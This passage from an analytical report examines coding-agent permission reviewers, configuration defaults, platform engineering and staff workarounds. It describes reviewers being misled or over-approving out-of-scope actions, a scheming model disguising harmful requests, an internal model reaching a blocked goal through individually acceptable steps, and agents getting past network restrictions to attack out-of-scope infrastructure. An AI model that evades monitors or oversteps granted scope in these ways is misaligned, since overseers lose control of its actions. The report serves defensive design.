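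On these tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of permitted actions, and Codex's blocked 10%. Neither reviewer was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), an earlier stress test of auto mode, introduced the same set of tasks and also found that most out-of-scope actions were approved.

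These percentages look disastrous beside the companies' own, but they measure something different. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer could have known those rules. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again, the results changed sharply:

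| | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the original ones because the reviewers gave some different answers the second time. Claude Code's reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes on the same 24 actions in three rounds, so it might block an action once and allow the same action later.

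Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risks and users' intentions. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer a stronger model without stating the scope, its mistakes rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. These results are compatible because a more capable model can interpret a request better but can't identify a restriction the user never mentioned.

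Yang and colleagues also examined the disputed practice of showing tool results to the reviewer, using the same test on several models. Seeing tool results didn't reduce the reviewer's mistakes overall when the request was vague, but it helped a great deal when the request stated the scope. Reviewers approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations without tool results, because the command contained only a job number, and 4% with them. Anthropic's reasons for hiding tool results still hold, since this test didn't expose the reviewer to planted instructions, but hiding them causes more mistakes than "the classifier rarely needs them" would suggest. Supplying selected facts, such as a job's owner, looks like the better way to reduce those mistakes.

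Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When all three agents repeated the full tasks with the scope written out, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which an engineer's instructions often won't be. Even so, writing down that agents may delete only their own user's files takes little effort and helps the agent before the reviewer has to intervene.

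A platform team can write many of these limits once for everyone. Administrators can tell auto mode which repositories, storage and domains to trust, and its reviewer also reads the project's standing instructions. OpenAI lets companies replace part of Auto-review's policy. Asking the engineer is the best way to resolve the remaining ambiguity, but auto mode encourages Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. That saves time on routine coding but works poorly for a request like "clean up old branches", where one question would make clear what the engineer wants.

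A reviewer may approve an action even when it exceeds a clearly stated limit. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one round with the scope stated, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible. It blocked all 46 high-risk actions. This may be a reasonable way to limit damage, but it doesn't enforce what the user agreed to. A company that wants an absolute limit should put it in a rule or a credential.

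### Misleading the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In tests by people and automated attackers, they found cases in which it could be misled into approving commands without the user's consent. OpenAI is fixing those cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty. Unlike a sandbox, which applies the same rule every time, a reviewer makes decisions that depend on the circumstances, so unusual circumstances can produce a wrong answer.

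The companies reply that the reviewer should be compared with what people would otherwise use. Many users who tire of prompts switch to bypass mode. For them, Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement, even though it lets through 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every request. This seems right, so the case for automated review depends partly on how few people keep reading requests carefully.

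Automated review is weaker against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where OpenAI's Auto-review doesn't check actions. OpenAI says Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against scheming. Anthropic's reviewer covers more actions and ignores the agent's explanations, so it can still catch a model that conceals its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule. But a model that knew the rules could look for harmful actions that none of them covers. Anthropic therefore treats the reviewer as a complement to monitoring a model's reasoning.

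A model can defeat checks on single actions without scheming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that kept pursuing a goal after an automated check blocked it. The check relied on a forbidden step being recognizable by itself, and the model reached the same result through steps that each looked acceptable. It wrote openly in its messages and its reasoning that it was avoiding the check. A reviewer that never reads the agent's prose, like the one in auto mode, would have missed this. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring it, added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop the work.

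## Defaults and settings that users cannot change

An automated reviewer protects only the sessions that use it. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's engineers get Auto-review instead because the company's configuration turns it on. A platform team writing such a configuration has to choose each setting's value and decide how easily an engineer can change it.

### One setting, four strengths

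Suppose a platform team wants agents' commands to have no network access. It could recommend that engineers turn access off, which has no effect until they do so. It could make "off" the default, which applies unless an engineer chooses otherwise, or a mandatory setting, which only an administrator can change. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes another option for Codex, the managed default, which an engineer can change during a session but Codex restores at the next launch.

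| Network "off" as a | At the start | If the engineer turns it on | Next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Whatever the engineer last chose | It stays on | On |
| Default | Off | It comes on | On, if the engineer saved the change |
| Managed default | Off | It comes on | Off again |
| Mandatory setting | Off | The program rejects the change | Off |

A managed default works well for temporary exceptions. An engineer who needs network access for one afternoon can turn it on without having to remember to turn it off. With an ordinary default, one line in the engineer's settings file can leave network access on for months.

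In Codex, administrators can require a sandbox and restrict the addresses that commands may contact. They can also prevent engineers from adding addresses to the company's allowlist. These rules don't turn on network access, so if an engineer's sandbox keeps it off, the agent can't reach a package registry that the administrator has approved.

### How strongly defaults affect people

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

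If 40 of every 100 engineers would turn on a protection on their own initiative, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 67. That is a large gain for very little work, but it leaves about 33 engineers without the protection. A mandatory setting would reach all 100, provided they use machines where it applies.

The effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant reduction in uptake. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A platform team therefore can't assume that its own default will have close to the average effect.

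*Framing the Default* lists three common explanations for why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Or they may compare other options with the default, which can make any alternative look like a loss.

To compare these explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score each study's design on how strongly each explanation would apply. Defaults had larger effects when they implied a recommendation or established a reference point, although the reference-point result weakened under a stricter statistical method. Effort made no detectable difference, but it barely varied across the studies, and it varies much more in real policies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by checking a box and later required a notarized statement.

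Published studies may overstate the effect of defaults if researchers tend to leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this. One of their tests even suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and adjusting for them raised the average effect to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

Later work on nudges, a broader group of interventions that includes defaults, was much less favorable. Mertens and colleagues had combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the data and reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, they estimated an effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to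 0.43, and considered the evidence inconclusive.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero doesn't mean nudges never work. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies many unpublished negative results to balance the positive ones. That assumption is wrong if most nudges do little and a few do a lot. Even under Maier and colleagues' model, effects in the intended direction average 0.26.

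Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately from other structural nudges, so their result doesn't replace the 0.68, but it does make uncritical confidence in that number hard to justify. Defaults also seem to be weaker in some areas than others. Jachimowicz and colleagues found smaller effects for environmental choices and speculated that people have firmer preferences there. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similarly negative conclusion about a wider set of climate interventions. Engineers often have firm preferences about their tools, so a default that conflicts with those preferences may not last.

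### An engineer starting a session

Effort is probably the best explanation for why an engineer who starts an agent to fix a failing test keeps the default settings. The engineer is thinking about the test and may not decide anything about the settings. Changing them can take a single keystroke, so the effort lies mostly in noticing that there is a choice and working out what it means. Time pressure probably makes the engineer more likely to keep the defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found that short decision times strengthened the advantage of defaults that favored taking an action.

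Once the engineer notices the setting, the implied recommendation matters more, because employees may reasonably assume that their security team chose the value for a reason. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well when people distrusted whoever had set them, so a platform team's past mistakes could make employees less likely to keep its next default. The reference point matters mainly to established users. Someone who has approved commands by hand for a year may see the switch to automated review as a loss.

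Agent settings also differ from many of the choices in this research because engineers are reminded of a restrictive setting whenever it interrupts their work, whereas an employee who is automatically enrolled in a retirement plan can forget about it. An engineer may not think about network access until a package download fails, and then turning on access is the quickest fix. Engineers are therefore more likely to keep restrictive defaults if the platform team has already made common tasks work within them, for example by providing an approved package registry.

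### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

OpenAI's May 2026 account of its internal setup includes an extract from config.toml, a file that normally holds a user's preferences. OpenAI's version turns on Auto-review and adds the engineer's development folder to the places where Codex may write. Adding the folder saves approval prompts for someone who works on several projects, but it also increases the damage an agent could do, because an agent fixing a test in one project can edit every other project in that folder.

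Engineers can normally change values in config.toml. A company can prevent this by adding a requirement, such as one that makes Auto-review the only permitted reviewer.

OpenAI puts its firmer limits in requirements.toml, which users cannot override. Codex may run in read-only mode or in the mode that lets it write to the workspace, but not in the mode with no sandbox. If an engineer selects a forbidden value, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies them. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the agent's exposure to planted instructions. Engineers can still turn web search off.

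The same file turns on the network proxy and sets it to block pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site, and to allow a Microsoft login address and all subdomains of openai.com. The file also lets Codex connect to programs on the engineer's own machine. The proxy would otherwise block these connections, which developers often need to test a web server or database.

OpenAI similarly lets administrators protect secrets by forbidding Codex to read particular files or folders, such as the folder that holds an engineer's login keys for other machines. The engineer can't weaken the ban. On native Windows, however, the ban covers Codex's own file tools but not programs that Codex starts from the shell.

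The third kind of file contains command rules, which match the first words of a command. An "allow" rule can let a command run outside the sandbox without approval, and OpenAI uses one for viewing pull requests. Rules that administrators place in requirements.toml can only require approval or forbid a command. The strictest matching rule applies, so an engineer's "allow" rule cannot override an administrator's ban.

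A ban can lead the agent to an equally harmful action. One example in OpenAI's documentation forbids the deletion command rm and suggests "git clean -fd" instead. That command deletes files that were never saved in version control, so the agent could follow the rule and still destroy work that nobody can recover.

#### Different rules for different teams

OpenAI delivers its requirements through its cloud service, the management system for company Macs, and files on each machine. It uses the last two to keep a common baseline while testing different configurations by team, user group or environment. Administrators can also vary the sandbox by machine, for example by making Codex read-only on laptops but letting it write on dedicated development machines. OpenAI warns that this relies on the machine's name, which isn't proof of its identity.

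Codex merges the three sources of requirements setting by setting. If the cloud requirements don't cover web search, a file on the machine can still restrict it. But Codex doesn't merge the cloud rules for different user groups. If one group's rules require read-only mode and another's forbid turning off approval requests, an engineer in both groups gets only the rules of whichever group comes first in the list. Administrators could easily miss this, because each group's rules look correct when read alone.

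Mandatory settings may also fail to load. When Codex starts, it looks for a valid saved copy of the cloud requirements and, if there isn't one, tries to download them. If the download fails, Codex starts without them, whereas Auto-review blocks an action if the reviewer returns no verdict. Starting without the requirements lets engineers keep working during an outage, but possibly without limits that the administrator believes are in force. A requirements file on the machine would still apply, so a company should put its most important limits there as well as in the cloud.

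### The change of Claude Code's default

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, approval prompts were still Claude Code's default. Anthropic introduced the mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview for Team plan customers and gave administrators a setting to disable it. Customers who used Claude through outside cloud providers could opt in from May 30, and from July 11 the mode was available to them without opting in, according to Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock*.

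On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team, would start in auto mode by default from August 14. Anthropic's staff already had that default. The company also stopped charging customers on those plans for the reviewer's extra model use, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off.

Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider kept the old default longer so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283. The wider default was in place by November 23, when Ganglani's *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) covered it. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health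 privacy law.

Users who had pinned a different starting mode kept it when the default changed, although on some plans Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch. This lets engineers who chose to approve actions themselves continue to do so. It also leaves bypass mode in place for users who had made it their default, and they probably had the most to gain from an automated reviewer.

Administrators can choose the mode in which sessions start, but engineers can still switch modes with a keystroke. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees in this way. Administrators can also disable auto mode, which removes it from the available modes and takes running sessions out of it once the setting reaches them.

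Anthropic doesn't let a settings file inside a project select auto mode or bypass mode, so an engineer who downloads someone else's project doesn't adopt that person's choice of mode. Sessions that run from a script start in manual mode unless someone specifies otherwise. Since there may be nobody to respond during these sessions, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged a way to approve it.

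The change doesn't show how much the default itself affects behavior. Employees told Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, but those users may simply prefer it to approving commands. To separate that preference from the default's effect, Anthropic would have to compare similar users who started with different defaults.

### Defaults that act on the agent

The harness also gives the model defaults through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that influence what an agent does when the user's request leaves something open. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past network restrictions during an internal hacking evaluation. They were running without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products.

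OpenAI then built a test of how often a model tries to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks used in that evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline, which used the lighter, more generic prompts with which OpenAI evaluates research models. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes a drop of more than 100-fold to the ChatGPT harness and prompt, so it is unclear whether both products produced the result.

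The finding is plausible, since stating the permitted scope had a similar effect on the agents that Yang and colleagues tested. However, OpenAI ran the experiments itself and changed the harness and the prompt together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The reduction is also relative to a baseline. If agents had attempted such a compromise in 20% of runs, a reduction to 1% of that rate would still leave one attempt in every 500 runs. A company running 10,000 similar tasks would expect about 20 attempts, and one success could be serious.

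The production prompt helps only the agents that receive it. A researcher who builds a new harness for an experiment may leave it out without thinking about it. A platform team can make this less likely by including its instructions in the standard research harness. Some evaluations will still need to omit them to test how a model behaves without them.

An agent may not follow the instructions even when it receives them, so OpenAI's fixes after the incident included technical limits. High-risk or untrusted model code must run in virtual machines, with separate network restrictions on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Those restrictions apply regardless of which prompt a researcher chooses.

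## Supported tools and what platform engineering research has found

Running a coding agent safely requires a sandbox, a network allowlist, suitable credentials and some form of review, and an engineer who configures these separately can easily get one wrong. A platform team can assemble them in advance as a supported path, a set of tools and workflows that the team maintains and makes easy to use. For the engineer with the failing test, this might be a button on the test report that starts an agent on a machine that already has the code and test tools. The agent would have permission to push only to a new branch.

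A supported path covers a whole job, from starting the agent to opening the pull request, while a default concerns one setting. A supported path also differs from a mandate, because an engineer who leaves it breaks no rule and loses only the platform team's help. Companies can combine supported paths with mandates, for example by letting engineers run any agent they like but forbidding all agents from accessing the production database.

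### Paved roads and golden paths

Netflix called its version the paved road. InfoQ's *The "Paved Road" PaaS for Microservices at Netflix* (2017) covers a talk by Yunong Xiao, who presented it as a sensibly configured platform of standard, compatible components that developers could still customize. Dianne Marsh, also of Netflix, described it that year as "a set of expectations and commitments" between the central teams and the engineers they serve, according to Zaayman, in *Is the Paved Road right for you?*

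Central teams at Netflix first check whether several development teams share a need before building a tool. If the need is too specific, the team that has it decides whether to build something itself. Several teams may then solve the same problem separately, and someone has to merge their solutions later. Netflix considers the new ideas this produces worth the extra work.

Spotify's *How We Use Golden Paths to Solve Fragmentation in Our Software Ecosystem* describes how the company's independent teams had adopted so many tools that engineers had to ask colleagues how to do things, which staff called "rumour-driven development". During an internal hack week, eight engineers wrote a tutorial on the recommended way to build a backend service and named it the Golden Path. Engineers could leave the path, but they would not get the same support. Spotify also expects to upgrade more systems automatically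 as more teams use the same tools. A platform team could deliver a sandbox fix to agents in the same way.

When Spotify's engineers complained that the tutorials were too long, the product manager responsible replied that the tutorials showed every step of the real process, so the process needed shortening. A platform team could do the same for agents by writing down everything an engineer must do to start one safely, then shortening the process if the list is too long.

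### What the DORA surveys found

DORA is a research program at Google Cloud that surveys people who build software. DORA (2024) compared respondents who used an internal developer platform with those who didn't:

| Measure | Platform users compared with others |
|---|---|
| Individual productivity | 8% higher |
| Team performance | 10% higher |
| Organizational performance | 6% higher |
| Throughput (how quickly changes reach production) | 8% lower |
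| Change stability (how rarely changes fail or need rework) | 14% lower |

Respondents whose employers required them to use the platform for everything, from development to release, reported 6% lower throughput. Productivity was 5% higher where users could complete their tasks without help from another team.

People can feel more productive while changes reach production more slowly. DORA suggests that a platform sends each change through more automated systems, such as security checks and deployment tools, and that every handoff adds time. The lower stability is harder to explain. Teams may take more risks because the platform lets them recover quickly, or the platform may let bad changes through. DORA also suggests that teams may build platforms because they are already struggling with unstable software and burnout.

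In that last case, the instability would have come before the platform. Suppose platforms have no effect on failures, and that there are 100 companies where 10% of changes fail and another 100 where 30% fail. If 40 of the more stable companies and 80 of the less stable ones build platforms, the average failure rate is about 23% at companies with a platform and 15% at those without. A survey would show a higher failure rate at companies with platforms, even though the platforms didn't cause the difference.

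The productivity gains have the same weakness. InfoQ (2024) noted that platforms had their biggest successes in large organizations, which differ from small ones in many other ways. DORA also defined platforms so broadly that 89% of respondents used one, and the remaining 11% may be an unusual group. A better test would be to give a platform to some randomly chosen teams first and compare them with the teams still waiting for it.

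DORA looked at platforms of different ages and found early gains, then a dip, then a recovery. The recovery could mean that platforms improve with time, or that companies abandon the bad ones, leaving mostly good platforms among the oldest.

*State of AI-Assisted Software Development*, DORA's 2025 report, focused on platform quality because 90% of organizations now had a platform. Platforms scored higher if respondents said they had more of 12 characteristics, such as being easy to use or helping to build secure applications. Greater use of AI had a strong positive association with organizational performance where platform quality was high, but almost no association where it was low. Better platforms were also associated with modestly higher throughput and slightly more instability. This doesn't contradict the 2024 finding that platforms were associated with lower throughput, because that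 survey compared having a platform with having none.

People who used AI heavily experienced more friction in organizations with good platforms. DORA hypothesizes that these platforms prevent inappropriate uses of AI, in which case some of the friction is a sign that the controls work. But the survey didn't establish whether the blocked uses were inappropriate, so the friction may have come from needless restrictions.

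The 2025 report is more careful about causes and describes its results as comparisons between groups. But respondents' general impressions of their platform affected how they rated each feature, and people who are happy at work may rate both the platform and the company's performance highly. The report also described the AI tools then available as sophisticated assistants rather than autonomous agents, so its findings may not apply to agents that work unattended for hours.

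DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers a framework for discussing what companies spend on AI and what they get back. In InfoQ's 2026 coverage, DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, again attributes the greatest returns to the organization around the AI tools, including the quality of its platform. That is plausible, but a framework for estimating returns can't show whether better platforms cause them.

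The most useful result for a platform team may be that, of the characteristics in the 2025 survey, clear feedback on whether a task had succeeded or failed was the most closely correlated with a good user experience. On a platform for agents, both the engineer and the model need that feedback. If the network proxy refuses a download, its error message could include the blocked address and the location of the approved package registry. A message that says only "connection failed" doesn't explain the refusal, so the agent might try another route.

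Understanding the stability result also matters more with agents, because they increase the number of changes that could fail. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls, and that it changed its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to roll back bad releases.

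### Flaws that developers cannot write

The tools on a supported path can also make some mistakes impossible. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) describes about a decade of this work at Google. Some security flaws are hard to keep out of a large codebase even when its developers understand them well. One is SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. With ordinary database libraries, preventing it depends on every developer handling such input safely every time.

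In Google's libraries, the function that sends a query now accepts only a special type of value, which developers can create only in ways that keep outside data separate from commands. If a developer supplies ordinary text instead, the program fails its type check. Google told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that its web framework uses the same method to stop outside data from running as code in a visitor's browser. Developers must clearly label any code that needs an exemption, and an expert must review it. Google says exemptions are very rare.

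According to Kern, the approach drastically reduced common types of defect across hundreds of applications and thousands of developers. This is Google's account of its own work, without a comparison group, but it is more convincing than the survey results because anyone can check the mechanism by trying to write the flawed code. Its scope is narrower, though, since a query can pass every type check and still delete the wrong records.

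The same libraries protect code that agents write, because the type check doesn't depend on who wrote the code. Platform teams could also build agents' tools this way. For example, a tool for canceling jobs could accept only the requesting user's jobs. However, an agent with shell access may be able to bypass the tool and contact the cluster directly, so its credentials need the same limit.

### From the laptop to a prepared machine

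Instead of running agents on laptops, among engineers' own files and logins, a company can give each agent a remote machine that contains only what its task needs:

| | Engineer's laptop | Prepared remote machine |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's reach | Potentially personal files, other projects and stored credentials | The code, tools and services that the platform team provides |
| Several tasks at once | Agents may interfere with each other's changes | Each task can have its own machine |
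| After a serious mistake | The engineer has to repair the laptop | The engineer discards the machine and starts another |
| Who maintains the limits | Often the engineer, within the company's settings | The platform team |

The payments company Stripe runs unattended coding agents, called minions, on such machines. An engineer usually starts one by tagging it in a Slack discussion, which the agent can read for context. Stripe's testing system also creates tickets for unreliable tests, with a button that starts a minion to fix them. Stripe described the system in *Minions*, a two-part account from February 2026.

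Each minion works on a "devbox", a cloud machine of the same type that Stripe's engineers use. Stripe keeps a pool of them running with recent code, so one is ready within 10 seconds. Devboxes have no access to real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe expects this isolation to limit any mistake to one devbox, so it lets minions run with full permissions and no approval prompts.

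A minion's work follows what Stripe calls a blueprint, which combines steps for the model with ordinary code. Stripe leaves the implementation to the model, but ordinary code always runs the style checks and pushes the branch. Stripe then runs the relevant tests out of more than three million. If some fail and have no automatic fix, the minion gets one more attempt. After a second round of tests, the branch goes back to the engineer whatever the result. Stripe limits the attempts because each round takes time and money, with diminishing returns.

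Tools are the main reason to treat the devbox claim with care. Minions can call a selection of nearly 500 internal and outside tools through a shared server, and some act on systems beyond the devbox. Stripe gives minions only a small subset by default and has a separate security framework to prevent destructive actions. The damage a minion can do is therefore limited to one devbox only if that framework also works.

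By the second part of the account, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 minion-written pull requests a week, up from 1,000. People review these changes but write none of the code. Stripe doesn't report how many runs fail, what the system costs or how many merged changes later cause problems. It says engineers often use an imperfect run as a starting point and finish the work by hand.

Minions also account for a small part of Stripe's use of AI. Stripe said in its *Developer keynote* that developers created over 57,000 pull requests with AI assistance in March 2026. At 1,000 to 1,300 a week, minions would produce about 4,400 to 5,800 in a 31-day month, equivalent to 8–10% of that number. The comparison is rough because the minion figure counts merged pull requests, while the keynote figure counts created ones. Engineers can still use Claude Code and Cursor, and they already write most of their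 code on devboxes, so devboxes may be much more widely used than minions.

Stripe built devboxes for people long before it had coding agents, so it is hard to estimate how much work its agent platform took. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* gives a better idea of the work needed to start from nothing. The author, whose company built a similar system and now sells it, estimates that creating an isolated service for agents takes about a month. Each session gets a new virtual machine, and a script copies in the code and installs its dependencies. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine, where a proxy adds them to approved requests.

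More than 30% of that company's pull requests now go entirely through Slack. The author also says the system takes a lot of maintenance and that the team spends all day improving it, which would be impractical for, say, a healthcare company. The team has considered switching hosting providers but hasn't, because the other provider uses gVisor, which makes Docker hard to support. The author has a product to sell, and so has a reason to emphasize how difficult it is to build one, but the compatibility problem is specific and resembles the one that Claude Code's users face with its sandbox.

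### Autonomy, ease and security

The same author argues that a coding agent can be powerful, easy to set up or secure, but in practice only two of these at once. An agent in bypass mode on a laptop is powerful and easy to set up. One that stops for approval at every step is easy to set up and fairly secure but can do little by itself. An isolated service can be powerful and secure, but someone has to spend a month building it. The author admits choosing bypass mode after tiring of approval prompts.

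The claim is roughly right for a developer working alone. Stripe's engineers, however, seem to get all three when they start a minion, because it is ready in seconds, needs no approvals and has limited access. The difficulty now falls on the team that maintains the devboxes. If that maintenance takes one person's full time, it uses a tenth of the capacity of a company with 10 engineers but a thousandth at one with 1,000, so large companies can avoid the trade-off more easily than small ones.

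Anthropic similarly calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. For example, before an agent can test code against a new type of database, someone has to provide a test copy, allow the connection and create a credential that works only on that copy. If engineers run agents on their own laptops, many may have to repeat this work, or may give up and turn the sandbox off. A platform team can do it once for everyone, though any mistake will then affect all the engineers who use the platform.

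Anthropic says that anything requiring network or host access breaks the sandbox's isolation, and it offers auto mode as a way to get high autonomy with little maintenance. Auto mode's reviewer misses some actions it should block, but developers can combine the sandbox and auto mode on a prepared machine, where the reviewer handles only requests that go beyond the machine's limits.

Stripe also keeps its system secure partly by excluding tasks that need real user data or production access. AI developers would find it harder to exclude the equivalent work. An agent that fixes product code can use a devbox, but one that runs training experiments needs expensive computing clusters and possibly valuable data or model weights. A small test copy may not reveal a problem that appears only in a large training run. An AI company could run experiments through a separate path with a fixed computing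 budget and read-only data, but the agent would still have access to much more than Stripe's minions do.

### Making the path worth choosing

Spotify's platform team could not rely on ordering engineers to use its tools. Tyson Singer, the company's vice president of engineering, says in Spotify's *A Product Story* that engineers who are told to do something "just shrug" and do what they want. Backstage, the internal portal that now hosts the golden paths, therefore had to be "the better solution, not the only solution".

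A former Netflix tools engineer, writing for the software company Moderne, sees an advantage in voluntary adoption. When a company can force staff to use a tool, high usage is weak evidence that the tool is good. Voluntary use is a better test of usefulness, but it doesn't show much about security, because engineers notice slow starts and failed downloads much more readily than an overly broad credential.

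Engineers are most likely to choose a supported path when it is the quickest way to do a common task. Stripe's button for unreliable tests, for example, appears on the ticket just when someone needs to fix the test. The path also has to let engineers finish the job without waiting for the platform team, which fits DORA's finding on independence. When a task doesn't fit the path, engineers need a way to leave it and return afterward. DORA recommends offering such exits, although they make the platform more complex. It also recommends asking users what isn't working.

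Even a good supported path takes a long time to reach every team. Spotify found that its technology migrations usually began quickly and then slowed, leaving a long tail of systems on older versions. It tries to move them more with incentives than with penalties. That approach suits choosing between build tools, where a late team mostly creates extra maintenance. With agents, the few teams that stay off the path may have the most unusual tools and the broadest access, so a company still needs firm limits on their credentials and network connections.

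## When staff go around central controls

An engineer who leaves a supported path may be following company policy, stretching it or breaking it. Suppose the agent fixing a failing test can't download a package because the network allowlist blocks the address. The engineer could respond in several ways:

| | What the engineer does | Who agreed to it | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved exception | Asks the platform team to add the address to the allowlist | The platform team | All the other limits |
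| Permitted opt-out | Turns on network access with a switch the company left available | Nobody in this case, but the company allows the choice | Any control the switch doesn't affect |
| Overly broad rule | Allows every command that begins with "python" | Nobody; the company allows rules but probably didn't foresee this one | Approval for other commands |
| Unapproved tool | Runs a different agent outside the company's settings | Nobody | Checks built into shared systems |

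Only using the unapproved tool clearly violates policy. But a workaround is any way of getting work done that avoids a control the organization intended to apply, and the broad approval rule is one because few actions still need approval under it. An opt-out is a workaround only if the organization wanted the control to stay on, in which case it shouldn't have offered the opt-out.

### The compliance budget

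For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The decision depended mainly on how compliance would help or burden the employee, and on how the employee thought it would help or harm the company. According to the researchers, people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. They proposed that companies treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget and manage it as carefully as money.

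Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden someone could measure, and that it accumulates across tasks. Her examples include employees who spent 30 minutes a day logging in and others who used gadgets to stop their screens from locking. An approval prompt therefore adds to the burden of password changes and everything else the security department requires. A platform team could make a reasonable request and still meet resistance because other teams have already used up employees' patience.

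Seventeen interviews can't establish where the limit lies, or whether there is a sharp one. The idea is more useful as a reminder to add up all the demands on an engineer than for predicting when they will stop complying.

### Shadow security

People who go around a control often still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed 118 interviews at one multinational company. All the participants knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. But some thought they couldn't both follow the official policy and get their work done, so they devised their own protections, which the researchers call shadow security.

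Security measures had slowed the work of 47 participants and blocked the main task of 53. Forty-three said they had resorted to practices the company hadn't prescribed. Slow IT support led 38 to find their own solutions. Thirteen described staff using colleagues' accounts because access took so long to set up. One recalled a new team member who got access about four months after joining and was by then about to leave.

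Homemade protections can give staff a false sense of security. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterward, but someone who found the stick might have been able to recover them. Similarly, an engineer might start an agent in bypass mode and rely on telling it never to touch production.

Such habits can spread through a team. In the interviews, 57 people said they worked with their manager or colleagues to understand security messages, and the three managers who took part said they had received no security training. A team lead who tells new engineers to use bypass mode could make it normal without the platform team knowing.

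The participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so people with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. But the interviewers didn't encourage them to report infractions, which may have kept the counts low. These problems were common among the people interviewed, but the counts aren't estimates of how common they are among engineers at an AI company.

### When a workaround pays

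This research suggests a rough rule. An engineer will go around a control when:

cost of complying > cost of the workaround + (chance of being caught × penalty)

These are all drawbacks from the engineer's point of view, so a workaround can make sense to the engineer even if it is bad for the company. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites a similar argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that users who reject security advice are being economically rational.

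In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have produced 720 prompts, and Auto-review left three. If each prompt takes 15 seconds to answer, an assumed figure, the 720 take three hours and the three take 45 seconds. An engineer could instead write a broad rule to avoid the prompts. If writing it takes a minute and there is a 1% chance of an objection that would take up an hour of the engineer's time, the expected time is 96 seconds (60 + 0.01 × 3,600). The rule would save almost three hours with 720 prompts, but with only three, it would be quicker to answer them.

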